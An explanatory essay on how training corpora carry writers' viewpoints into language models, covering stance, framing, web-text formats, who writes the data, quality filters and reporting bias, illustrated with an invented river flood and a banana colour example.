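# Viewpoints in Training Text and How Language Models Inherit Them

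## What it means for text to carry a viewpoint

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict what text comes next by training on a very large collection of writing. Almost everything it can state about rivers, governments or marriage comes from sentences that people wrote for their own reasons, such as to warn a neighbour or win an argument. Those people recorded facts, feelings and opinions, and left out whatever they thought wasn't worth mentioning. Researchers in computer science, linguistics and philosophy ask how much of the writers' outlook the model learns along with the facts, and whether anyone can remove it.

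An invented example shows the mixture. The river Harl floods a small town, and four people write one sentence each.

- An engineer, in a log: "04:10, Harl Bridge gauge, 6.2 metres."
- A reporter: "Forty families left their homes on Tuesday after the Harl burst its banks, the council said."
- A resident, in a diary: "Water on the stairs when I woke, and I have never been so frightened."
- A party activist, online: "The council starved our flood defences for years and now it wants sympathy."

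| A reader of the... | learns about objects | about people | about events | about the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log | the river's height at one bridge | nothing | only that someone took a reading | almost nothing |
| news report | homes, and a river out of its channel | forty families moved out | a flood, then a departure | the reporter relies on the council |
| diary | water on a staircase | one resident was at home | the flood reached this house by morning | fear |
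| comment | flood defences, allegedly neglected | the council, as culprit | years of low spending, allegedly | hostility to the council |

These four texts don't divide neatly into two of fact and two of opinion. Anyone with the council's budgets could check the activist's charge, and the diary may be the best evidence of when the water reached that street. The gauge reading is a measurement, but it depends on someone's decision to put the gauge at the bridge and not beside the allotments, so the log has no figure for the allotments.

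### Perspective, stance, attribution and framing

A text's *perspective*, or viewpoint, is the position from which it presents the world. It shows in what the text mentions, how it frames those things and how it judges them. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, collected 227 papers from language technology and neighbouring fields and found fifteen concepts used to capture it, from values and ideology to single claims. They use "perspective" as the umbrella term. They borrow the word *evaluation* from linguistics for a writer's attitude to, view of or feelings about a topic, and distinguish it from factual knowledge. They also hold that every text projects some perspective, even one that aims only to report. These two positions are in slight tension, because if perspective were only a matter of evaluation, the engineer's log would have none.

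*Stance* is the attitude, for or against, that a text expresses towards a claim, policy or thing. It always has a target, whereas an ideology is a stable set of ideas that a group applies across many topics. Stance also differs from mood. Daffara and colleagues give the example of an online post warning that a gun ban "will only cause deaths of innocent citizens". The wording is grim throughout, but the writer is in favour of guns. The diary entry about the flood is full of feeling but takes no stance on anything.

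*Attribution* is the part of a text that shows who holds or reports a claim, as in "the council said". In one scheme that the survey describes, an opinion has a topic, a holder, a claim and, optionally, a feeling, and attribution links the claim to its holder. Without it, "the council said forty families left" becomes "forty families left", and a reader can no longer tell whose count it was. The verb matters too, because a reporter who writes "the council revealed" instead of "the council said" is committed to the truth of the claim.

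*Framing* means presenting the same facts in a way that draws attention to some aspects over others. A writer frames by choosing what to include, what to emphasise, and what to present as the whole or as a detail within it. Daffara and colleagues give the example of a news report on the killing of a woman. Both "dead" and "murdered" are accurate, but "dead" leaves out that someone killed her. In the flood report, "the Harl burst its banks" makes the river the only actor. "The Harl came over a wall that the council had left unrepaired" could be just as true, and it includes the council's failure to repair the wall.

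Framing is also the hardest of these terms to define, and specialists agree only weakly on which concepts leave visible traces in text. The survey reports how strongly its three authors each thought the fifteen concepts were tied to particular words or constructions. Their scores correlated at only 0.31 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking, compared with 0.80 when they judged how many categories each concept usually has. Anyone who looks for viewpoint by counting loaded words should expect to miss much of it.

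### From a pile of text to an assistant

A *corpus* is a collection of text used to train or study a language model. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that the model processes and predicts as single units.

In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training process then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats both steps across the whole corpus. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, trace the idea to speech-recognition research of the 1970s. Pretraining treats the gauge reading and the activist's complaint the same way, because the model lowers its error by predicting either one as its author wrote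 it. Weidinger and colleagues accordingly describe such methods as poorly suited to telling correct information from incorrect.

A *base model* has had only pretraining and continues whatever text a user gives it. Developers turn it into an assistant by *post-training*, which is later training on chosen examples and on preferences between answers. *Fine-tuning* is the broader term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. An assistant's apparent opinions can therefore come from the pretraining corpus or from the people who chose the later material, and it takes an experiment to find out which.

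### A weak thesis and a strong one

The weak thesis is that corpora contain much opinion alongside neutral facts. On this view, an engineer's log is neutral, an activist's comment is not, and a good enough filter could separate them. Much practical work is based on this view. Daffara and colleagues point out that researchers who build software to label news articles "biased" or "unbiased" arguably assume that neutral, factual texts exist. Hardly anyone disputes that corpora contain opinion, and how much they contain can be determined by counting.

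The strong thesis is that no corpus is neutral, because even plain factual text reflects the viewpoint of whoever selected its facts and chose its words. The claims about selection and wording need different evidence. Selection includes where a river gauge is placed, since a report can only give the level measured there. Writers also generally mention the unusual more readily than the ordinary, a gap that researchers call reporting bias. Wording involves judgment even in a plain phrase like "forty families", because someone had to decide what counts as a family and whether to include a man living alone. Weidinger and colleagues use the same word as an example: a model may learn from its corpus that a family always consists of a father, a mother and a child. This can happen even if no sentence in the corpus expresses an opinion about families.

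Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, argues for the selection claim. Linguists who want to study how a person or group sees the world collect a representative sample of their speech. Rogers reasons that a training corpus is also a sample of what certain people said or wrote, so it represents a certain "picture of the world" whether or not anyone intended it to. Combining many such samples produces a blend in unknown proportions, not a standard or neutral language.

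An anonymous reviewer of Rogers's paper objected that web corpora had become so large that they were "the entire data universe" rather than samples. Rogers replied that anything short of all human speech and writing is a sample, and that web corpora are skewed ones. People have unequal access to technology and unequal means of protecting their privacy and copyright, and huge amounts of conversation are on closed platforms such as Facebook. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objected that for some purposes a model should reflect language as people actually use it. Rogers agrees, provided someone checks which people the data represents. For example, OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on articles that Reddit users had shared, which is a fair corpus for studying Reddit users but a poor one for studying everybody.

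The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment. Its argument is convincing about corpora, because someone always decides what to include, and using whatever text is easiest to get is also a decision. The argument supports the claim about wording less well. How much of a corpus's view of the world a model picks up is a separate, empirical question.

### Bias relative to what?

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *From Bias to Positionality*. They also argue that bias is deviation from a standard, so the word always implies a comparison. A law or a benchmark can supply the standard for a system that makes decisions about people, but nothing supplies one when someone asks a language model for a story or a paragraph on what makes a good marriage. The paper cites a review of 189 studies of bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of the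 term.

Their replacement is *positionality*, "the located, articulated, owned and contestable position from which anything is said". Their example is websites that require users to register under their real names. It makes little sense to ask whether such a policy is biased, because there is no universal standard for what a real name is. The company has to take a position on that, which people can then dispute.

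Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that a language model's text comes from a particular somewhere, one "that has forgotten its address". They reject two other views. One, which they attribute to the companies that sell the models, is that the text comes from nowhere and the model has at most some leftover bias for engineers to reduce. The other, which they take from a writer named Neuman, is that the text comes from everywhere, since the model contains many social identities without living any of them. They reply that this "everywhere" has passed through one particular corpus, one group of raters and one company's specification.

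They raise two objections to their own use of positionality. The first is that feminist scholars developed the idea to explain why marginalised people get less credit than they deserve, so it may be wrong to apply it to corporate products. The second is that a model has no life experience to speak from and cannot take responsibility for its output. They reply that they use the idea to examine why people give models too much credit, which does not require anyone to believe a model is a speaker.

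The point about missing standards seems right, but it is less clear that making it requires a new word. An experimenter has to measure a difference from some baseline. "Bias relative to a national opinion survey" names one and so can be measured, whereas "positionality" does not name one.

### What holds from every viewpoint

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes how Thomas Nagel arrived at what he called the "view from nowhere". First, we notice that our perceptions come from things acting on our bodies. We then notice that those things also act on one another and would exist even if nobody perceived them, so their real nature may not resemble how they appear to us. Finally, we try to form a conception of that nature that doesn't depend on any standpoint. For example, a room can feel hot to one person and cold to another while its temperature stays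 the same.

Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, called the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick". Eyes, cameras and satellites each pick up some things and miss others, and in her account knowledge is always "situated" in the same way. A partial view can still be correct, and Haraway also wanted "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world". She explicitly rejected the conclusion, which people sometimes draw from her argument, that every account is as good as any other.

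The strong thesis is weakest on plain facts. The Harl stood at 6.2 metres for the activist, the councillors and the resident on the stairs, and that number doesn't depend on who installed the gauge or why. A great deal of text states facts of this kind, such as dates, distances, boiling points and election results, and a model that learns them has learned something that holds from every viewpoint. The strong thesis would be false if it meant that no sentence is simply true. The version worth testing is about which true sentences a corpus contains and how they are worded.

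The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether even the best science reaches Nagel's "view from nowhere", because measurements rest on theories and instruments that people had to judge sound. It also reports a reply from Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, that calibration, cross-checks and a systematic search for sources of error can settle disagreements by reasoned judgement. These procedures fall short of Nagel's ideal but may be enough for most purposes.

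### Wikipedia's neutrality rule

The best-known procedure of this sort for ordinary prose is Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" rule. According to Risker's *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (2026), it was the first policy that editors wrote for the English edition, in February 2001. The rule allows opinions but requires editors to attribute them. For example, an article may not state that a certain player is the best in baseball, but it may report that named experts have praised him. Editors state uncontested facts without attribution and avoid verbs such as "claimed" that cast doubt on a speaker. When views conflict, editors give each one space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of what they or the general public believe.

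Under this rule, the activist's sentence would become something like "Opposition politicians blamed the flood on cuts to the council's defence budget", with a reference. That sentence is true whichever side the reader is on. It removes the feeling but keeps the accusation and its source. This is encouraging for the weak thesis because it shows that people can turn an opinion into a factual statement about that opinion, using a method that others can learn and check.

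Editors who follow the neutrality rule still have to select what to include. In June 2026, a working group proposed a short common version of the rule for all language editions that describes articles as a summary of "the information and points of view found in reliable sources". An article is therefore neutral relative to a body of sources, and someone has to decide which sources are reliable. If no reliable outlet covered the activist's complaint, the article will not contain it. One editor responded to Risker that there is no neutral point of view, that editors' search for consensus often ends in a vote, and that the vote naturally comes out differently in different languages. The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, also reported variations and inconsistencies between the language editions' policies.

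Critics also say that the standard has changed. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, quotes his January 2002 draft of the rule, which said that an article should represent all sides of a dispute fairly and never imply that one of them is correct. He contrasts this with the current wording, which emphasizes proportion and reliable sources. The Washington Examiner opinion article *What happened to Wikipedia’s neutrality?* (2026) dates the change to August 2005, when editors began to discourage "undue weight" for discredited ideas, and argues that the encyclopedia has become the voice of the establishment. Defenders of the current rule answer that giving equal space to a fringe claim and a well-supported one misleads readers about the state of the evidence. Both sides want neutrality but disagree about which positions an article should be neutral between, and even careful attribution of opinions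 cannot settle that disagreement.

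## What web and book corpora contain, and whose writing they keep

Neutral prose of the kind Wikipedia's rules require makes up a small part of what language models train on. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by format. "Knowledge articles", which they define as neutral writing from a moderated site or a reputable source, made up 3.6%, compared with 22.9% for personal blogs.

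The text came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in open pretraining corpora. Wettig and colleagues defined 24 formats and had a large language model label a sample of pages. They then trained a small classifier, a program that assigns texts to categories, on those labels and ran it over the whole corpus. Among pages the large model labeled with high confidence, the classifier gave the same label to about 92% overall and about 80% in the worst category, so the shares below are estimates.

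| Format | Whole corpus | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Essays, editorials, memoirs and similar | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
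| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The two right-hand columns show the mix that remains after a quality filter, a classifier that scores each page so that developers can keep the best. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. The DCLM filter scores them for resemblance to a reference collection of mostly conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. With each filter, Wettig and colleagues kept roughly the top 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens.

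Blogs, comment sections and reviews make up a third of the unfiltered corpus. That share falls to about 21% under one filter and rises to about 40% under the other, although developers use both filters for the same purpose. Another sixth of the unfiltered corpus is product pages, press releases and "about us" pages, where organisations present themselves. These shares don't measure how many opinions the corpus contains, because a blog post can consist of a bus timetable and a news article can be a government's script. Newer schemes describe pages in more detail. One called Essential-Web has twelve fields, including format, according to *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026). But a format label still applies to a whole page, and viewpoint varies from sentence to sentence.

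### How much inner life the text contains

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, studied shorter stretches of text. They built a dataset called NarraDolma by drawing about 13 million three-sentence passages from 3.7 million documents in Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens. The passages come from twelve of Dolma's sources, including general web crawls, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and the old books of Project Gutenberg. They left out code, mathematics and scientific papers.

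They scored the passages on eleven dimensions taken from the theory of narrative. Three of these concern what goes on inside somebody's head:

- *Focalization* is the degree to which a passage presents events through one person's perceptions, thoughts and feelings instead of from outside. On a scale from 1 to 5, "she walked through the crowd" scores 1. "She scanned the faces in the crowd, certain that someone was watching her" scores 5.
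- *Internal emotion* is how central a character's feelings are to the passage. Shaking hands count for something, and a direct description of fear counts for more.
- *Internal cognition* is how central a character's thoughts, beliefs, reasoning and wishes are.

Two more dimensions about characters are conflict and change of state, such as recovery from an illness. Four describe the setting: how concrete the language is, how much sensory detail it has, and how firmly it places the reader in a particular time and in a particular place. A year or a city name alone raises the time and place scores, even if the passage describes nobody's feelings. The last two dimensions record which of two neighbouring events came first and whether either caused or enabled the other. Johnson and colleagues also used an existing event detector to compute event density, the number of events per token.

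These scales measure how far a text conveys what something was like for someone, which is one part of perspective, but they don't measure stance. Of the four flood texts, the engineer's log would score 1 for focalization, emotion and cognition but high for time and place. The diary entry would score high for focalization and emotion. The activist's comment is the most partisan of the four, but it would probably score low on focalization because it describes nobody's experience from the inside.

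To check the scores, one author rated 400 passages by hand, and two other people rated overlapping subsets. Agreement averaged 0.75 for the character dimensions and 0.69 for the setting dimensions on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Johnson and colleagues then compared three language models with the human ratings and chose Gemma 4 because it was cheap and accurate enough. They used it to label 25,000 passages for each of the two groups of tasks, trained a pair of small classifiers, NarraBERT, on those labels, and ran the classifiers over all 13 million passages.

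On 200 held-out passages rated by humans, the classifiers' average alpha for character and setting was 0.68. Alpha was highest for focalization, at 0.78, and lowest for sensory detail, at 0.52. The typical error was a little over half a point on the five-point scale. The classifiers are accurate enough to compare Reddit with Wikipedia but not to judge a single passage. A bigger worry is that most of the reference ratings come from one person, so the classifiers partly reproduce that person's understanding of the scales.

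The three inner-life features had an average correlation of 0.75 with one another (1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step). Focalization and cognition were the most closely correlated, at 0.82. The three had a weak negative correlation with grounding in time and place, at -0.23, so one score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Passages full of someone's thoughts and fears are only slightly less likely than others to include when and where things happened, so a filter that removed them would also remove many dates and places.

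Reddit and the Gutenberg books scored high on conflict and focalization (telling events from a particular person's viewpoint) and lower on grounding in time. Wikipedia was the reverse. Among formats, creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections had the highest focalization. Pages about crime and law contained a lot of conflict but mostly described it from outside.

Individual texts often differ widely from these averages. Johnson and colleagues compared how much scores vary within a source with how much they vary across the whole collection, where a ratio of 1 means equal variation. The ratio averaged 0.96 for sources and 0.89 for formats. Wikipedia was relatively uniform, at 0.68, while Reddit, at 1.09, was more varied than the collection. A developer who dropped Reddit to remove personal experience would lose a lot of impersonal text and leave plenty of personal text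 in other sources.

NarraDolma deliberately over-represents narrative, with three quarters of the sampling limited to passages that an automatic story detector had accepted. The absolute shares therefore don't apply to Dolma itself, and only the comparisons are informative. Even with this emphasis on narrative, scores on the five character dimensions cluster near 1, and most passages reveal little or nothing of what goes on in anyone's mind.

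### What a model loses without opinion text

Many developers would give up opinion text if the model lost nothing by it. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment relevant to that choice. A *register* is a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as instructions, narrative or opinion. The experiment used the English part of HPLT, a web corpus in which a classifier had already labelled each document's register. The opinion register covers reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, and contains about 416 billion tokens, compared with 695 billion for informational description and 545 billion for narrative.

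Myntti and colleagues trained a separate model on each register. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy over nine standard multiple-choice tests of school science, general knowledge and common sense.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Texts that both instruct and inform | 46.45% |
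| Unsorted web text | 45.75% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.23% |
| Opinion | 44.66% |
| How-to instructions | 44.66% |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 44.15% |
| Informational description | 43.73% |
| News only | 41.79% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.76% |

The paper ranks opinion fourth among the single registers, although its final score is level with that of instructions. Opinion did better than informational description and much better than news, which is surprising if one expects models to learn facts best from factual text. News did relatively well on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, but poorly on most other tests.

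Next, they mixed registers. A model trained on equal parts of instructions, descriptions and texts that combine the two reached 46.56% accuracy, the same as a model trained on FineWeb, a widely used filtered corpus. Making opinion a quarter of the mix raised accuracy to 47.51%, the best result in the study. Adding narrative as well lowered it slightly to 47.23%, and then adding forum discussions lowered it to 46.36%.

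A gain of 0.95 percentage points is small, and since there was only one model per mix, nobody knows how much of it a second run would reproduce. The pattern across tests makes the gain more believable. The opinion model was strongest on three tests of common sense, including one about social situations, and adding opinion to the informational mix greatly improved the score on another of the three, CommonsenseQA. A likely reason is that people who complain about a landlord or recommend a film mention what people want, expect and resent, which manuals and encyclopedias seldom do.

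Experiments by Wettig and colleagues partly support this. They trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. On a similar set of tests, the models averaged 55.1% with the DCLM filter, which raises the share of blogs and comments, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu, which cuts both, and 51.6% with no filter. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, the FineWeb-Edu model did worse than the unfiltered one. However, the best mix of formats they found for HellaSwag and MMLU together kept most of the blogs but almost none of the user reviews, so some kinds of opinion text are more useful than others, at least for passing these tests.

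The results suggest that removing opinion from a corpus makes a model worse, mainly at understanding people. They don't show what removal would achieve, because none of the tests measures whether a model has picked up its writers' opinions. They also don't show that a model needs any particular opinion. The benefit of opinionated text may come from the everyday knowledge that people use when they argue, in which case a developer could change the balance of opinions in a corpus without losing that benefit.

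### Who writes it, and in which languages

Rogers argues that a corpus is a sample of certain people's language, but for most web text nobody can say who those people are. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which documents a corpus of Somali web pages, lists its writers' demographics as "unknown" because a web crawl doesn't record them.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) partly worked around this in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl that had a page describing the owner, and extracted the owners' roles, interests and locations. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, creative and media occupations such as writer, designer and photographer were the most common. Among the sites whose country they could identify, the United States and the United Kingdom were by far the most common, followed by India, Canada and Australia.

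Organisations can own most of the sites even though personal blogs are the largest format, because Lucy and colleagues count websites while Wettig and colleagues count tokens, and organisations' pages tend to be shorter. Lucy and colleagues' method also misses people who write online without a site to describe, including most people who post on forums or leave reviews.

More is known about the sources that developers add deliberately or treat as models of good writing. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, reviewed the evidence on several of them:

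- On Wikipedia, a small number of editors write most of the content, men outnumber women, and rural areas have fewer editors and thinner coverage.
- In Books3, a collection of pirated e-books that was once common in training corpora, the most prevalent authors were American and British, especially writers of romance, mystery and children's books.
- OpenWebText is a copy of GPT-2's Reddit-linked training collection. Just 1% of its 311,000 web domains supply 75% of the documents, and British and American news outlets lead the list. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

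Reddit users chose the links for that corpus and professional journalists wrote much of the linked text, but neither group resembles the general public.

Older books are even more skewed toward men. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) estimates the sex of Japanese book authors from their names, using 1,000 names for each year. Between 1900 and 1999, the estimated share of men ranged from 92% in 1944 to about 66% in 1998. Corpus builders can't make up for the women who weren't published in the 1940s by choosing different books from that decade.

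Language excludes more people than any of these factors. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes mC4, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl that covers 101 languages. It puts the English part at 2.7 trillion tokens and the Javanese at 600,000. The Javanese figure, about five novels' worth of text, looks too low for a language with tens of millions of speakers and may be a count of pages. Even then, the English part would be thousands of times larger. The review adds that text in the smaller languages is much noisier. The kinds of text also differ between languages. About 60% of the Somali corpus comes from collections of news and blogs and less than 1% from Wikipedia, so a model trained on Somali text learns about Somalia largely from journalists and bloggers.

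### What quality filters keep

Raw crawls contain so much spam, boilerplate and pornography that developers have to filter them. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI trained a classifier to tell trusted text from a random sample of Common Crawl, and used the classifier's scores to decide which pages to keep. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter, with Wikipedia, Books3 and OpenWebText as the trusted text, and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They chose school newspapers because they could learn a lot about a school's surroundings from its postcode.

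Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. A school's average score was one percentage point higher for each doubling of the median house price, or for each increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree. All the demographic factors together accounted for only about 14% of the variation between schools.

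Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. An article that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than one that didn't, with topic and length held equal. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's scores, but the examiners' marks hardly did. Answers about whether advertisements exaggerate scored far higher than answers about whether to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal experience.

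The filter also didn't favor accurate text. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers had rated as reliable or unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores between the two groups. A developer who used such a filter to get more factual text would mostly have got more text written in the style of news.

Lucy and colleagues extended the test to ten filters, some of which judged quality and others only whether a page was in English. The filters kept individuals' pages slightly more often than organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. One set of rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. This seems at odds with the penalty on "I" and "you" in the school newspapers, but that result compares articles of equal length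 on the same topic, whereas many organisations' pages are short product listings, which almost any filter marks down.

The quality filters acted largely as topic filters. One used a classifier trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. When the researchers kept the top-scoring 10% of all pages, they kept 32% of the pages from news and media sites. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring 10%, they removed 31% of home inspectors' pages. Most of the quality filters were slightly more likely to remove pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

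The English detectors removed pages from some regions more often than others. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site in Eastern Asia as a page from a site in Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, while others were entirely in English but contained foreign names that led the detector to misclassify them. Asian pages still scored lowest after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. They found no significant link with a country's GDP, which suggests that the cause is how people in a place use English rather than how rich they are.

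More recent audits find similar side effects. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that quality classifiers pick up irrelevant features such as text length, and that they work by discarding bad pages, not by finding ones that resemble the good examples. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested filters meant to reduce harm. Filters that use a reference set for comparison removed 11.2% to 44.6% of all mentions of named people, places and organisations in the sample, while the quality filters left most of the toxic text in place.

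In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in twelve open corpora. An automatic detector found it in 0.007% of documents in RedPajama and in no more than 0.18% of documents in any of the twelve. It found it in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, the strictly filtered corpus they used as a baseline. Of the 16 filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove web pages that the detector had classed as African American Language than pages it had classed as White Mainstream English.

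Their own checks show that the detector is poor. Three native speakers read a sample of the texts it had flagged, and found features of the dialect in only 23% of those it had scored as most likely to contain them. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The comparison of filters used the same detector at a high setting, so some of the text that the 13 filters removed was probably junk worth removing. The conclusion that the dialect is rare in these corpora is safer because many of the apparent examples were false, although the detector must also have missed some real ones.

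In C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, the native speakers judged that about half of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were social media posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the documents that the detector had picked out shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on this text would get most of its examples of the dialect from performance and advertising, and few from people talking to one another.

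Better filters would not fix this. Deas and colleagues tested the 16 filters on transcripts of conversations between speakers of the dialect, and 11 scored the transcripts higher than song lyrics or tweets. But hardly anyone puts such transcripts online, so a web crawl contains few for the filters to keep.

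## Why text misrepresents ordinary facts and events

A corpus can give a false picture of the world even if every sentence in it is true, because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. This reporting bias is the easiest part of the strong thesis to test, since anyone can compare how often planes crash with how often people write about crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 0.7 million times and "hugged" 0.6 million times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". Writers mentioned somebody's eyes about 390 times as often as somebody's spleen, although nearly everyone has both. Gordon and Van Durme also compared the counts with American accident statistics for 2006.

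| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of such crashes in web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Plane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

There were about 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash, yet plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions, or roughly 2,700 times as many per crash. This figure is only a rough guide, because people on the web also write about crashes in other years and countries.

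Gordon and Van Durme's main explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's *maxim of quantity*, which holds that people in a conversation give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A speaker mentions a pencil's color if it is blue but not if it is yellow, and people don't write "I paid for the book and then I owned it". People also write about what they care about. A report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed but leaves out the chipmunks. Similarly, people don't report a scratch on someone's arm, even though most arms don't have one.

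Writers save the reader's time by leaving out what the reader already knows. This isn't dishonest or even careless, but a language model starts training without that knowledge. Gordon and Van Durme mention an early example from Cyc, a large, hand-built database of common sense. According to its founder, Douglas Lenat, Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its records from that time was famous.

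### How selective mention changes the proportions

Suppose that a thing comes in several varieties. A variety's share of the mentions is its share in the world times the chance that a writer mentions it, divided by the sum of the same product over all varieties:

share of mentions = (share in the world × chance of mention) ÷ (sum of these products for all varieties)

In an invented example, people write about 1,000 bananas, of which 900 are yellow and 100 are green. They mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 20% of the green ones.

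| | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 900 | 100 |
| Chance that the writer mentions the colour | 1% | 20% |
| Mentions of the colour | 9 | 20 |
| Share of all colour mentions | 31% | 69% |

Someone who learned about bananas only by counting colour words would conclude that most are green. Collecting ten times as much text wouldn't help, because it would contain 90 mentions of yellow and 200 of green, the same proportions as before.

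Correcting the error requires knowing the mention rates. Dividing 9 by 1% and 20 by 20% recovers the 900 and the 100. But writers don't state their mention rates, and a fruit importer's rates differ from a cookery writer's, so to make this correction a model would have to infer from context what kind of person is writing.

What writers leave out is also informative. In the example, 971 bananas appear without a colour, and 891 of them (92%) are yellow. A reader who understands why people leave colours out will picture a banana with no stated colour as yellow, and will usually be right. A program that only counts colour words can't make this inference. Experiments are needed to test whether a language model can.

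### Testing models on colours

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332% more frequent in Google Books than "yellow banana". To test whether language models reproduce this distortion, they needed a record of real colours that didn't come from text, so they paid online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of the eleven basic English colours. They then sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that can be any colour, such as cars.

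Writers in Google Books put a colour word before an object's name in 5.6% of mentions if the object comes in one colour, 9.7% if it comes in a few, and 20.3% if it can be any colour. This fits Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to give no more information than needed, since readers already know what colour a carrot is.

Paik and colleagues then had 14 text-only models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". For one-colour objects, the best models from three families chose the right colour 34% to 43% of the time. Picking the colour that most often comes before the object's name in Google Books gave the right answer 44% of the time. Overall, the models' colour rankings correlated more strongly with the book counts (0.63) than with the workers' ratings (0.40 to 0.43). The researchers concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand.

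In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the test to shape, material and size with ViComTe, a dataset they took mostly from labelled photographs. They compared BERT, a text-only model, with Oscar, a model of the same design also trained on captioned images. After they tuned the wording of the questions for each model, Oscar named the typical colour 68% of the time and BERT 47%. For material the scores were 66% and 45%, and for shape 81% and 76%. The two models did about equally well at judging which of two things is larger.

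Oscar's advantage could have come from training on pictures or from training on captions, which tend to describe what is visible. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues trained another model on the captions alone. It matched the human colour ratings better than the ordinary BERT did, though not as well as Oscar. This suggests that BERT did worse partly because of the kind of text it was trained on. In sentences from Wikipedia, for example, the most common colour for a penguin is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species.

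Both studies used small models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that larger versions did no better and suggested that the solution lay in the data. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the colour test on much larger text-only models and got a different result. The table gives the results for one-colour objects. The GPT-3 and PaLM models first received five worked examples.

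| Method | Correct colour |
|---|---|
| Counting phrases in Google Books | 43.9% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 40.4% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 82.3% |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 53.0% |
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 73.2% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 80.8% |

Across all 521 objects, PaLM's correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66 between the smallest and the largest version, while its correlation with the book counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. Because these models were also trained without pictures, this is strong evidence against a natural limit on what models can learn from text alone, at least for colour.

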